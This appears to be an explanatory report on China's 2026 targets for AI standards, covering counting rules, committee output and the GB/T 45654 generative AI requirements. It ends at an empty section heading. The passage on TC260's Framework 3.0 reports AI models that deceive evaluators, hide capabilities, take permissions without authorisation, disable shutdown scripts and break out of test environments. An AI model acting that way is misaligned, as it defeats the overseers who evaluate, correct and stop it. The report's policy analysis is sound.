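# China's 2026 targets for national and international AI standards

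## What the 2024 guidelines set as targets

The 2024 guidelines, whose official title begins *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, are a Chinese government plan for writing technical standards on AI. Four government bodies published them in mid-2024. The targets for 2026 are to create at least 50 new national and industry standards, help write at least 20 international standards, and have more than 1,000 companies publicising and applying standards.

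A technical standard is a document that sets a common way of doing something, such as defining a term, exchanging data between devices, or testing a speech recogniser. Most Chinese standards are voluntary, but they carry some weight because the state encourages their use in government procurement and public services, under rules translated in SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022). SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, is a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards work.

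Dong Jian, one of the main drafters of the guidelines, argued in a television interview that standards set a threshold for entering the market, that safety standards draw red lines, and that standards also work as a passport to foreign markets, as Zhu, Sun and Wang (2024) reported in *事关人工智能产业标准化建设 最新指南发布!专家解读*. The reasons for setting a numerical target are partly administrative. Article 3 of the statute in AppInChina's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires governments from the county level up to put standards work into their economic plans and budget for it, and published documents are easy to plan for and count. But a count measures output, not quality or use. China's leadership had already acknowledged this problem in its 2021 outline for standardization, which aimed to move from quantity and scale to quality and benefit by 2025, according to Xinhua's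 *中共中央 国务院印发《国家标准化发展纲要》*.

### The bodies and their documents

Eight Chinese bodies matter for the targets:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs industrial policy and was lead author of the guidelines.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, was a co-author.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, was another.
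- The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the fourth author, approves projects for voluntary national standards and issues the finished texts.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) is the market regulator to which SAC belongs.
- SAC/SC42 is the national subcommittee for AI standards.
- TC260, the National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee, writes most of the standards on AI safety and security.
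- The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under MIIT and Dong's employer, drafts many of the texts.

Ministries and technical committees are closely connected. *Recent Chinas Standardization Development* (Xu, 2026) explains that technical committees usually sit in institutions under ministries, and that most of them write industry standards as well as national ones. Around the time of the guidelines, MIIT also published a plan for its own AI committee, which would write industry standards. SESEC noted that the committee's secretariat would sit in the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, another institute under the ministry.

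These bodies produce several kinds of document, and only some of them fall under the target of 50.

| Document | Code | Issuer | Binding | Within the target of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | State Council, or a body with its authority | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary national standard | GB/T | SAC | No | Yes |
| Guiding technical document | GB/Z | SAMR and SAC | No | Unclear |
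| Industry standard | Varies by sector | A ministry | No, with rare exceptions | Yes |
| Association standard | Varies by association | An industry association or alliance | No | No |
| Committee technical document | Varies by committee | A committee's secretariat | No | No |

Local governments and individual companies also write standards, but these do not affect the targets. Association standards are common in fast-moving fields, and Standards Portal, a website of the American National Standards Institute, gives AI as an example. The committee documents are even less formal. TC260's secretariat describes its practice guides as "standards-related technical documents" in *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI.

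SAMR's *行业标准管理办法* (2023), in force since June 2024, bars ministries from writing industry standards where a voluntary national standard already exists, or for technical requirements that cut across ministries and industries. General-purpose AI standards therefore belong mostly at the national level.

It is unclear whether GB/Z guiding technical documents count as national standards. Committees may write one where a technology is still under development, which describes much of AI. The Standardization Law divides national standards into mandatory and recommended ones and has no third class. Yet SAMR approves GB/Z documents in the same series of announcements it uses for national standards. SAMR's *关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告* (2026), for example, approved 16 of them, including a framework for grading AI devices. Journalists blur the distinction further. In June 2026, *《人工智能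 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (Ma, 2026) presented eight guiding documents on connecting AI agents as eight national standards.

### From project approval to publication

Anyone may propose a voluntary national standard. A technical committee assesses the proposal and applies to SAC, which puts the project out for public comment, generally for at least 30 days. If SAC agrees, it issues a project plan. A working group then writes a draft, and the public generally has at least 60 days to comment. The committee reviews the revised text and seeks consensus; if it votes, three quarters must be in favour. An outside review institution checks the file, and SAC then approves, numbers and announces the standard. Companies get a transition period before it takes effect.

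According to SESEC's translation of the rules, drafters of a voluntary standard generally have 18 months from the project plan to submit a final text, with a possible six-month extension. Drafters of a mandatory standard have 24 months, with a possible 12-month extension. A voluntary project that SAC approved on the day the guidelines appeared would normally have been submitted for approval by January 2026. One approved in July 2025 could still be in draft at the end of 2026 without missing a deadline.

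So a project plan is weak evidence of a finished standard. SAC's *国家标准委关于下达2026年第七批推荐性国家标准计划及相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) covers 397 projects across all fields in a single batch, 300 for new standards and 97 for revisions. Counting such projects as standards gives a much larger figure than counting announcements.

### From the 2020 guide to the final text

China's earlier AI standards guide, the *National New Generation AI Standards System Construction Guide* (2020), set only one numerical target, which was for committees to finish preliminary research on more than 20 key standards by 2021. It also called for a standards system to be "initially established" by 2023, in the translation from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Preliminary research comes before drafting, so the 2020 guide had no target for published standards.

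MIIT's science and technology department wrote the replacement alone at first. Its draft is dated 17 January 2024 and was open for public comment for two weeks, according to *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The draft expanded the list of key technologies from five to 12, by SESEC's count. It added large models, AI agents and embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical bodies), and dropped quantum and brain-inspired computing.

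The draft already contained all three of the later targets, plus a fourth that was dropped. In the Chinese draft, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南*, this fourth target was for at least 60% of planned projects on shared key technologies and applications to produce standards. SESEC also read it that way, but CSET reversed it, describing the target as the share of standards that come from such projects.

The final text is dated 5 June 2024, and the central government posted it on its website on 2 July. It drops the 60% goal, adds three authoring bodies and a seventh part on AI in manufacturing, and removes smart manufacturing and smart homes from the list of industry applications. CSET's translation of the final text, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), is dated October 2025, and CSET had seen no newer edition when it published the translation.

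The seven parts, with an example of what each covers, are:

- basic general-purpose standards, such as definitions of AI terms;
- basic support, meaning data, chips, computing and software tools, with data labelling as an example;
- key technologies, such as metrics for evaluating large models;
- intelligent products and services, such as phones that older people can use easily;
- "new-style industrialization", the official term for upgrading industry, which includes virtual pilot tests of factory processes;
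- industry applications, such as AI in healthcare;
- safety and governance, such as methods for assessing ethical risks.

The four bodies did not divide the 50 standards among these parts, so 50 standards on chips and data formats would meet the target just as 50 on safety would. For industry applications, the only task the text gives committees is to "conduct standardization research".

### What the wording leaves open

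The Chinese original, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), sets the domestic target as 新制定国家标准和行业标准50项以上 (newly formulate 50 or more national and industry standards). News reports, including Xinhua's *China to formulate over 50 standards for AI sector by 2026* (2024), give the figure as "more than 50", a tiny error because 以上 normally includes the number itself. It matters more that the target is for newly formulated standards.

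The phrase leaves out revisions, which other plans count. For example, SAMR's *以标准提升牵引设备更新和消费品以旧换新行动方案* (2024), a plan for standards to support the replacement of old equipment and consumer goods, sets a goal of formulating or revising 294 national standards. The guidelines also give no baseline for what counts as new. It could be the date of the guidelines, the day they appeared, the beginning of 2024, or some earlier point. Nor do they include a list of the 50 standards or a scoring method. The agent documents show why a method would help. Ma counted eight of them, all under one serial number, GB/Z 185-2026, while Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*, counted seven. A strict scorer might count the whole series as one standard, or exclude it because it consists of guiding documents.

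"Formulated" most naturally means issued, because under the rules on national standards, formulation covers the whole process from proposal to approval and issuance. An official who wanted a bigger number could still use the word more loosely to include unfinished drafts.

The international target is looser by design. It calls for China to participate in formulating 20 or more international standards (参与制定国际标准20项以上). Any report that China planned to "issue" 20 international standards is wrong, because international organisations issue them and China is one participant. Shenzhen Daily's *China to set 50 new standards* (2024) correctly uses the phrase "participate in the formation". The guidelines set no minimum for participation. Leading a project would count, and on a generous reading so would sending one expert to a working group. The guidelines also don't specify which organisations' standards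 qualify. Xu separates the standards of ISO, IEC and ITU, the main international bodies, from those of global groups such as IEEE, and including the second group would affect the count.

"By 2026" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, but Chinese planning usage favours the later date. SAMR's target of 294 standards "by 2025", for example, consists of 129 for 2024 and 165 for 2025, so it covers all of the deadline year. Read the same way, the AI targets run to 31 December 2026. Unlike SAMR's plan, the AI guidelines do not break their targets down by year.

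No body is required to report whether the targets are met, so MIIT may announce that China has met them or say nothing. The closing section of the guidelines, on "assurance measures", covers committees, staff training and publicity, but does not require a progress report or set a review date or penalty. The Standardization Law does not require a report on the targets either. Article 29 sets up statistical reporting only on the implementation of mandatory standards, and the periodic evaluations that SAC must organise cover the effects of standards already in use.

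### The 1,000 companies

The company target is the least clear of the three, and translators disagree about what it requires companies to do. The Chinese is 开展标准宣贯和实施推广的企业超过1000家. The word 宣贯 combines "publicise" and "carry through", and usually refers to the briefings and training that follow a new standard. CSET translates the companies' task as to "engage in standards indoctrination, implementation, and promotion". SESEC took the target to mean companies taking part in official publicity sessions, while Shenzhen Daily wrote of companies that "adopt and advocate" the standards. A company that only sent an employee to a briefing would count under SESEC's reading, but clearly not under the newspaper's.

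The grammar favours the more demanding reading, since the companies carry out the work. The rest of the guidelines supports the less demanding one. In the section on assurance measures, industry associations and technical committees do the publicising and companies are the audience. That is also the usual division of labour. *A Study on the Effectiveness of Standard Promotion and Implementation* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that technical committees did most of this work for a set of important national standards outside AI, and that there was little earlier research on it.

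Xinhua put the number of AI companies in China at more than 4,500 in mid-2024. The target of 1,000 companies equals a little over a fifth of that number, but it is not limited to AI companies. A car maker or hospital supplier that applies an AI standard could also count.

No public count toward the target of 1,000 companies has come to light, from the government or anyone else. In July 2026 SAC/SC42 held a meeting in Beijing to promote the agent documents. Zhou reported that an MIIT official there said more than 70 leading companies, universities and research institutes had helped draft them, and that CESI's deputy head promised regular publicity sessions, but Zhou gave no attendance figure. Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026), which covered an MIIT vice-minister's announcement in August 2026 that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, also had no figure for companies.

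Under Article 27 of the Standardization Law, companies must publish the numbers and titles of the standards they apply, so someone could in principle test the stricter reading by searching those declarations for AI standards and counting the companies. The search might be laborious, because the article encourages the use of a central online platform only for association standards and companies' own standards, not for the national and industry standards that a company applies. Only the organisers have the attendance lists for briefings.

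## Counts of new national and industry AI standards

Officials do not appear to have published a running total for the target of 50 new standards. The closest figure comes from SAC, which reported on 26 June 2026 that China had developed and released more than 40 national AI standards since the start of 2025, according to 证券时报's *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*. This figure is useful because it has a start date and counts only national standards that SAC has issued, but it leaves out industry standards and everything from 2024.

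SAC gave three examples: a method for testing the performance of AI servers, a series on large models, and a series on grading smart devices. The smart device series consists of GB/Z guiding documents, so SAC apparently includes such documents in its total, even though they may not count toward the target.

MIIT's figure of nearly 200 key AI standards, which vice-minister Xin Guobin gave on 26 August 2026, is much larger but harder to interpret. Xinhua's Chinese report used the verb 研制 (develop) but not 发布 (release), which SAC had used, so Xin may have included finished drafts that had not yet been issued. Xinhua's English report, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), includes the words "so far", which suggest a total for all years rather than a count since the guidelines appeared. Neither report defines "key" or separates national standards from industry ones.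 The figure therefore cannot be compared directly with the target of 50 new standards.

The latest official figures, from 24 November 2026, do not include a new total. Sun Wei, a deputy director of SAMR's standards innovation department, said China had released foreign-language editions of a first batch of 15 national AI standards and was translating 78 national standards into 12 languages (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). The 78 may include standards from before the guidelines. They may also include drafts, because SAC's project plans can provide for a foreign-language edition before a standard is finished.

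### The committee's portfolio

The largest reported figures come from SAC/SC42, the national AI subcommittee. SESEC attended the subcommittee's meetings twice in 2025 and recorded the totals in its *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The national AI standards framework contained 280 standards in July 2025 (83 national and 197 industry) and 344 by December (136 national and 208 industry).

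The subcommittee and a national coordinating group had identified these standards as part of the framework. SESEC describes the 344 as "planned" and the 64 additions as newly identified for development. It gives no breakdown by stage, so the total may include published standards, drafts and projects that no one has started writing. The framework had 136 national standards in December 2025, but six months later SAC counted only 40-odd that it had released since the start of that year.

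The portfolio is better evidence of where committees are directing their work. National standards made up 53 of the 64 additions (83%), compared with 30% of the July total. This is consistent with the SAMR rule that keeps general-purpose technical requirements out of industry standards.

Xin's figure of "nearly 200" is close to the number of industry standards in the portfolio. The match may be a coincidence, and nothing in the reports of Xin's statement supports the idea that MIIT was counting those standards.

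### The sum against 50

If the clock starts in July 2024, when the government posted the guidelines, four groups of documents count toward the target:

- national standards that SAC issued from July to December 2024;
- national standards that it issued from January 2025 to 26 June 2026;
- national standards that it issued after that date;
- industry standards that ministries issued at any time since July 2024.

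SAC's figure of "more than 40" covers the second group. That means at least 41 standards, so the other three groups together need to supply only nine.

There is no published total for new national AI standards. A reader could count them from six months of SAC announcements, which list each national standard with its number and date, but would have to decide which titles count as AI.

There are signs of further output after June 2026, but no count. SAMR released another batch of national standards in July, some on AI, according to Newsquawk's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation relases a batch of important national* (2026). In June, SAC had said that standards for assessing companies' AI maturity and evaluating high-value uses of AI would appear soon, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*.

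Industry standards alone could supply the nine more needed to reach 50, since nine is only about 4% of the 208 industry standards in the December portfolio. The total would stay below 50 only if ministries had issued almost no AI standards in two and a half years and SAC had added almost none outside the period it counted. This is an inference, because no official figure gives the number of industry standards issued since July 2024. SAC's figure may also include some revisions, which the target excludes. But so few more are needed that China has very probably passed 50 if SAC's way of counting is right.

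### Three series and the unit of counting

How SAC counts makes a large difference to its total because committees now write many AI standards as series. The parts of a series share a number, but each has its own title and is listed separately in SAC's announcements. On the day SAC gave its total, it also presented a series on AI agents as seven national standards, which suggests that it counts every part.

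GB/T 45288 is a series of voluntary national standards for general-purpose large models. Part 1 sets out a reference architecture and general technical requirements, Part 2 covers how to test models, and Part 3 covers how to grade the maturity of services built on them. The cover of Part 2, 国家标准化管理委员会's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), gives 28 February 2025 as the date of both issue and entry into force, and the preface lists Parts 1 and 3 as already published. SESEC's report that the three parts appeared on 29 December 2025 is therefore wrong.

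The numbering supports the earlier date. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued GB/T 45654, a safety standard with a higher number, on 25 April 2025, according to CSET's translation of SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The error does not affect the sum, because both dates fall within the period SAC counted.

The series is also growing. In February 2025 the plan had five parts, including Part 4 on computer vision models and Part 5 on multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data. SESEC found both still in development in December 2025, along with a Part 6 on code-generating models and a Part 7 on speech models. The committee was writing the last two as GB/Z guiding documents, so the series may end up with two types of document.

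The GB/Z 177 series grades how intelligent a device is. SAC said the series would help expose products that are smart in name only and support government policies to promote the industry. SAC/SC42 planned nine parts: a reference framework, general requirements, and one part each for mobile devices, small computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. According to SESEC, all nine were in final approval in December 2025.

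SAMR's announcement of 30 April 2026 confirms the publication of only seven of the nine parts of the AI terminal intelligence grading series. It omits Part 5, on televisions, and Part 6, on glasses. A gmt8press news item, *The release of artificial intelligence terminal intelligence grading standards*, nevertheless lists both products among those the published series covers. SAC may have approved the two parts separately. Their project numbers end in a different code from those of the other seven, which may mean that a different department manages them.

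The seven-part GB/Z 185 series is meant to let AI agents from different companies work together. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains the process. A registration service first verifies an agent, gives it a unique identity code and issues its credentials. The agent then registers a description of what it can do, so other agents can find it. Before two agents exchange work, each checks the other's identity. They can then work in pairs or groups and use outside tools. The parts cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, capability descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use.

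plusstd's catalogue entry *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026) dates the part on identity codes to 22 May 2026, about a month before SAC presented the series to the press. SESEC reported that SAC plans to make the identity-code documents mandatory standards after trials. Companies might then need a Chinese-standard identity code for every agent they run in China.

SAC also said that in fast-moving fields it would issue guiding documents (GB/Z) first, to build consensus quickly. These may make up a growing share of new AI documents, so it matters more whether they count toward the target.

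The table shows how SAC's figure changes under four counting rules, assuming that SAC counted all 17 published parts of the three series separately. It starts from 41, the lowest count that fits "more than 40".

| Counting rule | Standards in SAC's figure | Still needed for 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every part counts, guiding documents included | 41 | 9 |
| Each series counts once, guiding documents included | 27 | 23 |
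| Every part counts, the two GB/Z series excluded | 27 | 23 |
| The large-model series counts once, the two GB/Z series excluded | 25 | 25 |

The lower results would each fall by two if SAC had also issued and counted the parts on televisions and glasses. They could fall further if, as is likely, the 40-odd standards include other series or other guiding documents. For example, SAC/SC42 was writing GB/Z documents on AI chips and robots.

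Under the strictest rule in the table, the gap is 25 standards, which industry standards could still fill because 25 is 12% of the 208 in the portfolio. The ministries would have to issue standards steadily to do so, whereas a handful of documents would be enough under SAC's own method.

### Use, quality and authorship

None of these totals measures whether companies use the standards, and none of the 17 published parts is mandatory. Ma reported that in December 2025 Inspur, a Chinese technology company, became one of the first pilot users of the agent protocols, in a group of about 27 organisations that included Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom. SAC issued the final documents several months later. Ma relies partly on Inspur, which helped write the series, and gives no figures for how many agents use the protocols.

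A standard's quality is also hard to judge from its title and number. Part 2 of the large-model series, for example, is detailed. In it, 国家标准化管理委员会 lists 46 tasks, 30 that test understanding and 16 that test generation, ranging from sorting texts into categories to translating speech. Testers need at least 200 test items for each ability and must run the test three times and average the results. They can score answers with software, human judges or another large model.

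The same standard requires a model to pass the basic tests before it takes the advanced ones, but gives no pass mark. None of its 46 tasks tests whether a model can use outside software tools, which is now central to how AI agents work. The standard also defines two tasks inconsistently. A summary table defines "text expansion" as adding detail to an existing passage and "text continuation" as writing what comes next, but the detailed clauses swap the two definitions, so two laboratories could both follow the standard and test different abilities under the same name.

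CESI is listed first among the more than 70 organisations that drafted the standard, and Dong Jian, who helped draft the 2024 guidelines, is the first individual listed. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Zhipu also took part, so companies that build large models helped design the tests for them. Developers commonly help write standards because they have much of the expertise, but this gives them a chance to favour tests that suit their products. SESEC identified Siemens as the only foreign company involved in Parts 1 and 2.

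MIIT counts more than 70 drafters for the agent series, but Ma put the number at a little over 30.

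## Counts of AI safety standards and the output of TC260

SAC gave three examples of its more than 40 national AI standards, none of which is a safety standard, according to TMTPost's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* (2026). TC260, the committee behind most safety standards, comes under CAC, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. One of the seven parts of the 2024 guidelines covers safety and governance, but the guidelines set no separate target for it, so there is no official target for how many such standards China should have.

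There is also no agreed definition of an AI safety standard. Chinese has one word, 安全 (anquan), for both safety (preventing accidents and unintended harm) and security (protection from deliberate attack). TC260's main standard on generative AI has "security" in its drafters' English title, but the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) mostly uses "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) calls TC260's new AI working group, WG9, an "AI security" group, while Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) calls it an "AI safety" group. A search for only one of the English words could miss relevant documents.

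The word "safety" in Chinese AI standards also covers political content. A draft standard on training data treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety, along with protecting people from physical harm, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. A broad count of Chinese AI safety standards therefore includes documents that many foreign readers would call content regulation.

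### TC260's documents by type

The clearest breakdown of TC260's AI work dates from early 2025. By then the committee had published 12 voluntary national standards on AI security, one technical document and three practice guides, according to SESEC (2025). It was also developing one mandatory national standard, six voluntary ones and another guide.

Only the national standards can count toward the target of 50, and only if SAC issued them after the clock started. Some or all of the 12 may be too old. At least four newer ones qualify:

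- GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content;
- GB/T 45654-2025, on basic safety requirements for generative AI services;
- GB/T 45652-2025, on the data used to train and fine-tune generative AI;
- GB/T 45674-2025, on data annotation, the work of tagging examples for training.

SAC may have left these four standards out of its total of more than 40. The titles of the three voluntary standards begin with "Cybersecurity technology", whereas the titles of SAC's examples all begin with "Artificial intelligence". If SAC excluded all four, counting them would reduce the number still needed to reach 50 from nine to five.

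The labelling standard is the only mandatory one of the four. It took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a consultancy's guide for companies. It covers explicit labels, which users can see or hear and which warn them that content is generated, and implicit labels in a file's metadata, which let platforms detect such content automatically.

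TC260 can publish technical documents and practice guides more quickly, and it often does so when a risk becomes urgent. In spring 2026, after the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in China, TC260 released a draft practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing it, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. In May, TC260 issued ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications, which the World Internet Conference (2026) described as a "principle-based and reference technical document".

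Outside observers sometimes refer to TC260's practice guides as standards. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) used the word for a document on emergency response that TC260 had issued as a practice guide. A count based on such headlines will be higher than one limited to documents with GB or GB/T codes.

### From TC260-003 to GB/T 45654

The basic requirements for generative AI are an example of a technical document becoming a national standard. Drafting of the national standard began in June 2023, a month before CAC and six other departments issued interim rules on generative AI, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs' *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (2024). The rules were broad and companies needed more detailed instructions, so in February 2024 TC260 published a technical document, TC260-003, for them to follow while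 the slower work on the national standard continued.

The committee released a draft of the national standard for comment in May 2024. SAC issued the final version on 25 April 2025, but TC260 did not post the text until 30 June, and the standard took effect on 1 November. The whole process took 29 months.

The draft dropped one of the technical document's strictest rules. TC260-003 had required companies that built on another developer's foundation model to use one registered with the authorities, which ruled out foreign open models such as Meta's Llama 3. Geopolitechs attributes the change to objections from industry and experts. TC260-003 had also required providers to suspend service to users who entered three illegal or harmful prompts in a row or five in a day. The draft let each provider set its own limits, and the final standard kept that change.

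The final standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and content too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information. Its main numerical requirements are:

| What the provider checks | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Illegal or unhealthy content in a data source | No more than 5% of the sample |
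| Generated content free of all 31 risks | At least 90% of the sample |
| Manual check of training data | At least 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly |
| Questions for testing generated content | At least 2,000, updated monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, updated monthly |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 500, updated monthly |

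A provider samples a data source before collecting from it and samples the collected material afterwards. If more than 5% of either sample is illegal or unhealthy, the provider must not train on data from that source. It must also filter all training data. Later it tests the model's output, before any outside filter has processed it, against the 90% threshold. The two percentages are in the main text, while the minimum sizes of the samples, keyword library and question banks are in an appendix marked "for reference".

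The second of the two refusal tests prevents a developer from doing well by making the model refuse every political question. Its bank includes questions about China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs" that the model should answer.

The test questions lean toward political and social content. The standard calls for at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, but only 20 on each of the other 14. The first two groups therefore account for 850 of the 1,130 questions allocated to specific risks, or 75%. Providers can choose how to divide the remaining 870 needed to reach 2,000.

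GB/T 45654 is voluntary, but its introduction links it to the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so companies that need to register such a service have a strong reason to follow it. But CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete to release models quickly.

### The governance framework and the standards plan

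TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a general guide to AI risks and possible responses. The framework influences which standards the committee writes but is not itself a standard. The first version appeared in September 2024 and the second in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, because version 2.0 added measures for each stage from development to use.

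In January 2025, TC260 released a draft AI Security Standards System for comment, which matches existing and planned standards to the risks in the 2024 framework. SESEC lists three risks inherent in the technology (in models and algorithms, data, and systems) and four that arise from its use (to networks, the physical world, people's thinking, and ethics).

Version 2.0 then set out five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it. TC260 was already recruiting experts for a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The committee had not updated its standards plan to match version 2.0 by spring 2026, and AI Safety in China expected the update to be one of WG9's first tasks.

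TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, under CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework covers AI agents at length, with an appendix of about nine pages on managing their risks. It also covers models that obtain permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide what they can do. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of others that broke out of test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI's ability to improve itself could put the speed and direction of its development beyond human control.

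### WG9 and its proposals

TC260 announced WG9 on 20 March 2026. Until then, a special group for emerging technologies, which also covered quantum computing, had handled most of TC260's AI safety work. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9, and its vice-chairs include officials from China's cybersecurity emergency team and a police research institute. WG9 began with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens.

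The group discussed eight project proposals for 2026 and five standards already in development at its first meeting on 31 March, according to SESEC. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards at the second meeting, on 12 and 13 May. The 16 may include the eight from March, so adding the two numbers could count some projects twice. The 16 were also still proposals, further from publication than the drafts in TC260's January 2025 count.

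WG9 met again on 18 July. Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a post from a news digest account, announced that standards in six areas would soon go out for public comment. These standards are unlikely to be ready before the 2026 deadline, because GB/T 45654 took 11 months to go from public comment to issue. At that pace, a draft released for comment in August 2026 would become a standard in July 2027.

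Two of WG9's projects are for mandatory standards. One sets requirements for AI companions and other services that imitate human interaction, in support of a regulation that took effect in July 2026. WG9's leaders expected approval in April 2027, after the deadline for the 50. The other covers AI agents that operate software or devices for a user, including rules on permissions, human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs and emergency shutdown. SESEC reported objections that the definition of an agent was unclear, the technology was immature and binding rules might hold back innovation.

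WG9's list does not cover all AI work, even within TC260. The committee's data security group has its own proposals on how agents process data and on protecting the personal information of AI users.

### Outside counts

Observers outside the Chinese government have published several figures, but they cover different things:

| Source | Date | Figure | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
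| SESEC | Early 2025 | 16 | TC260's AI security documents: 12 national standards, one technical document, three guides | Published |
| SESEC | Early 2025 | 8 | TC260's AI security documents: seven national standards, one guide | In development |
| CSET | December 2025 | 4 | Selected translations on generative AI safety: one technical document, three draft national standards | Mixed |
| SESEC | April 2026 | More than 400 | All TC260 national standards on cybersecurity and data security | Published |
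| SESEC | April 2026 | More than 80 | All TC260 national standards projects | In development |
| Trivium China | May 2026 | 16 | National standards discussed at one WG9 meeting | Proposed |
| Tech Jacks Solutions | May 2026 | 83 | "TC260 National AI Standards" | Published |

None of these figures is a running total of published AI safety standards. SESEC's figures from early 2025 come closest because they separate types of document and stages of work, but they predate the four standards issued later that year. The table's two figures of 16 are unrelated, because one counts published documents of three kinds and the other counts proposals.

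Tech Jacks Solutions' figure of 83 is hard to believe as a count of TC260's AI standards, because the committee would have had to go from 12 standards to 83 in about 16 months. The number matches SESEC's July 2025 count of national standards, including unpublished projects, in the portfolio of SAC/SC42, the AI subcommittee. Tech Jacks Solutions may have confused the two committees.

Concordia AI follows the subject closely, but its briefs mostly report individual plans. For example, TC260 proposed eight new standards in a 90-page report on agent safety, six of them priorities for the next one to two years (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026). Concordia AI disclosed in the same brief that it had joined WG9, so it now takes part in the work it tracks.

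TC260's total of more than 400 standards includes hundreds that have nothing to do with AI, and it also leaves out AI safety standards from other committees. For example, SAC/SC42's working group on trustworthy AI wrote GB/T 46347-2025, published in October 2025, which covers how to assess an organisation's ability to manage AI risks. It sets out levels of risk, the elements that contribute to them, the capabilities needed to handle them and a way to score the result. SESEC notes that the drafters drew on the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 but built their own assessment model.

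A common claim is that China issued as many AI standards in the first half of 2025 as in the previous three years. The table cannot confirm this because none of its figures cover only those six months or only the three years before them. The claim is plausible for TC260 alone, because SAC issued at least three of the committee's AI standards in April 2025, compared with 12 in all the years up to January. Testing it would require the issue dates of those 12 standards and a rule on whether to count AI standards from other committees.

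### Content control and severe risks

The four TC260 standards from 2025 mainly concern training data, generated content and labels. None of the 31 risk types in GB/T 45654 mentions loss of control or weapons, although "promotion of terrorism" and "endangering national security" might cover some requests for help with an attack. The standard also requires developers to check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and to protect privacy and copyright.

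CSET (2025) concludes that China's generative AI standards reflect the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also criticises the months-long delays in publishing the full text of new standards. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue with China on catastrophic risks, but argues that parts of the state's approach to safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

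Others see signs of a broader agenda. The Carnegie Endowment argued that version 2.0 of the framework, which already covered the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons, could preview future technical standards. At WG9's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", meaning risks from the most capable models. But TC260's six priorities for 2026, as AI Safety in China lists them, are closer to everyday use: grading applications, assessing companies' security capabilities, humanlike services, agents, guardrails, and data protection.

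The evidence favours CSET's reading of the standards published so far, since the severe risks appear mainly in non-binding frameworks. Official priorities may keep them there for a while. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly capable AI but ranked it a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Agents are the most likely exception. TC260's 90-page report deals mostly with practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The mandatory agent standard would make some of those ideas binding.

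## China's part in international AI standards

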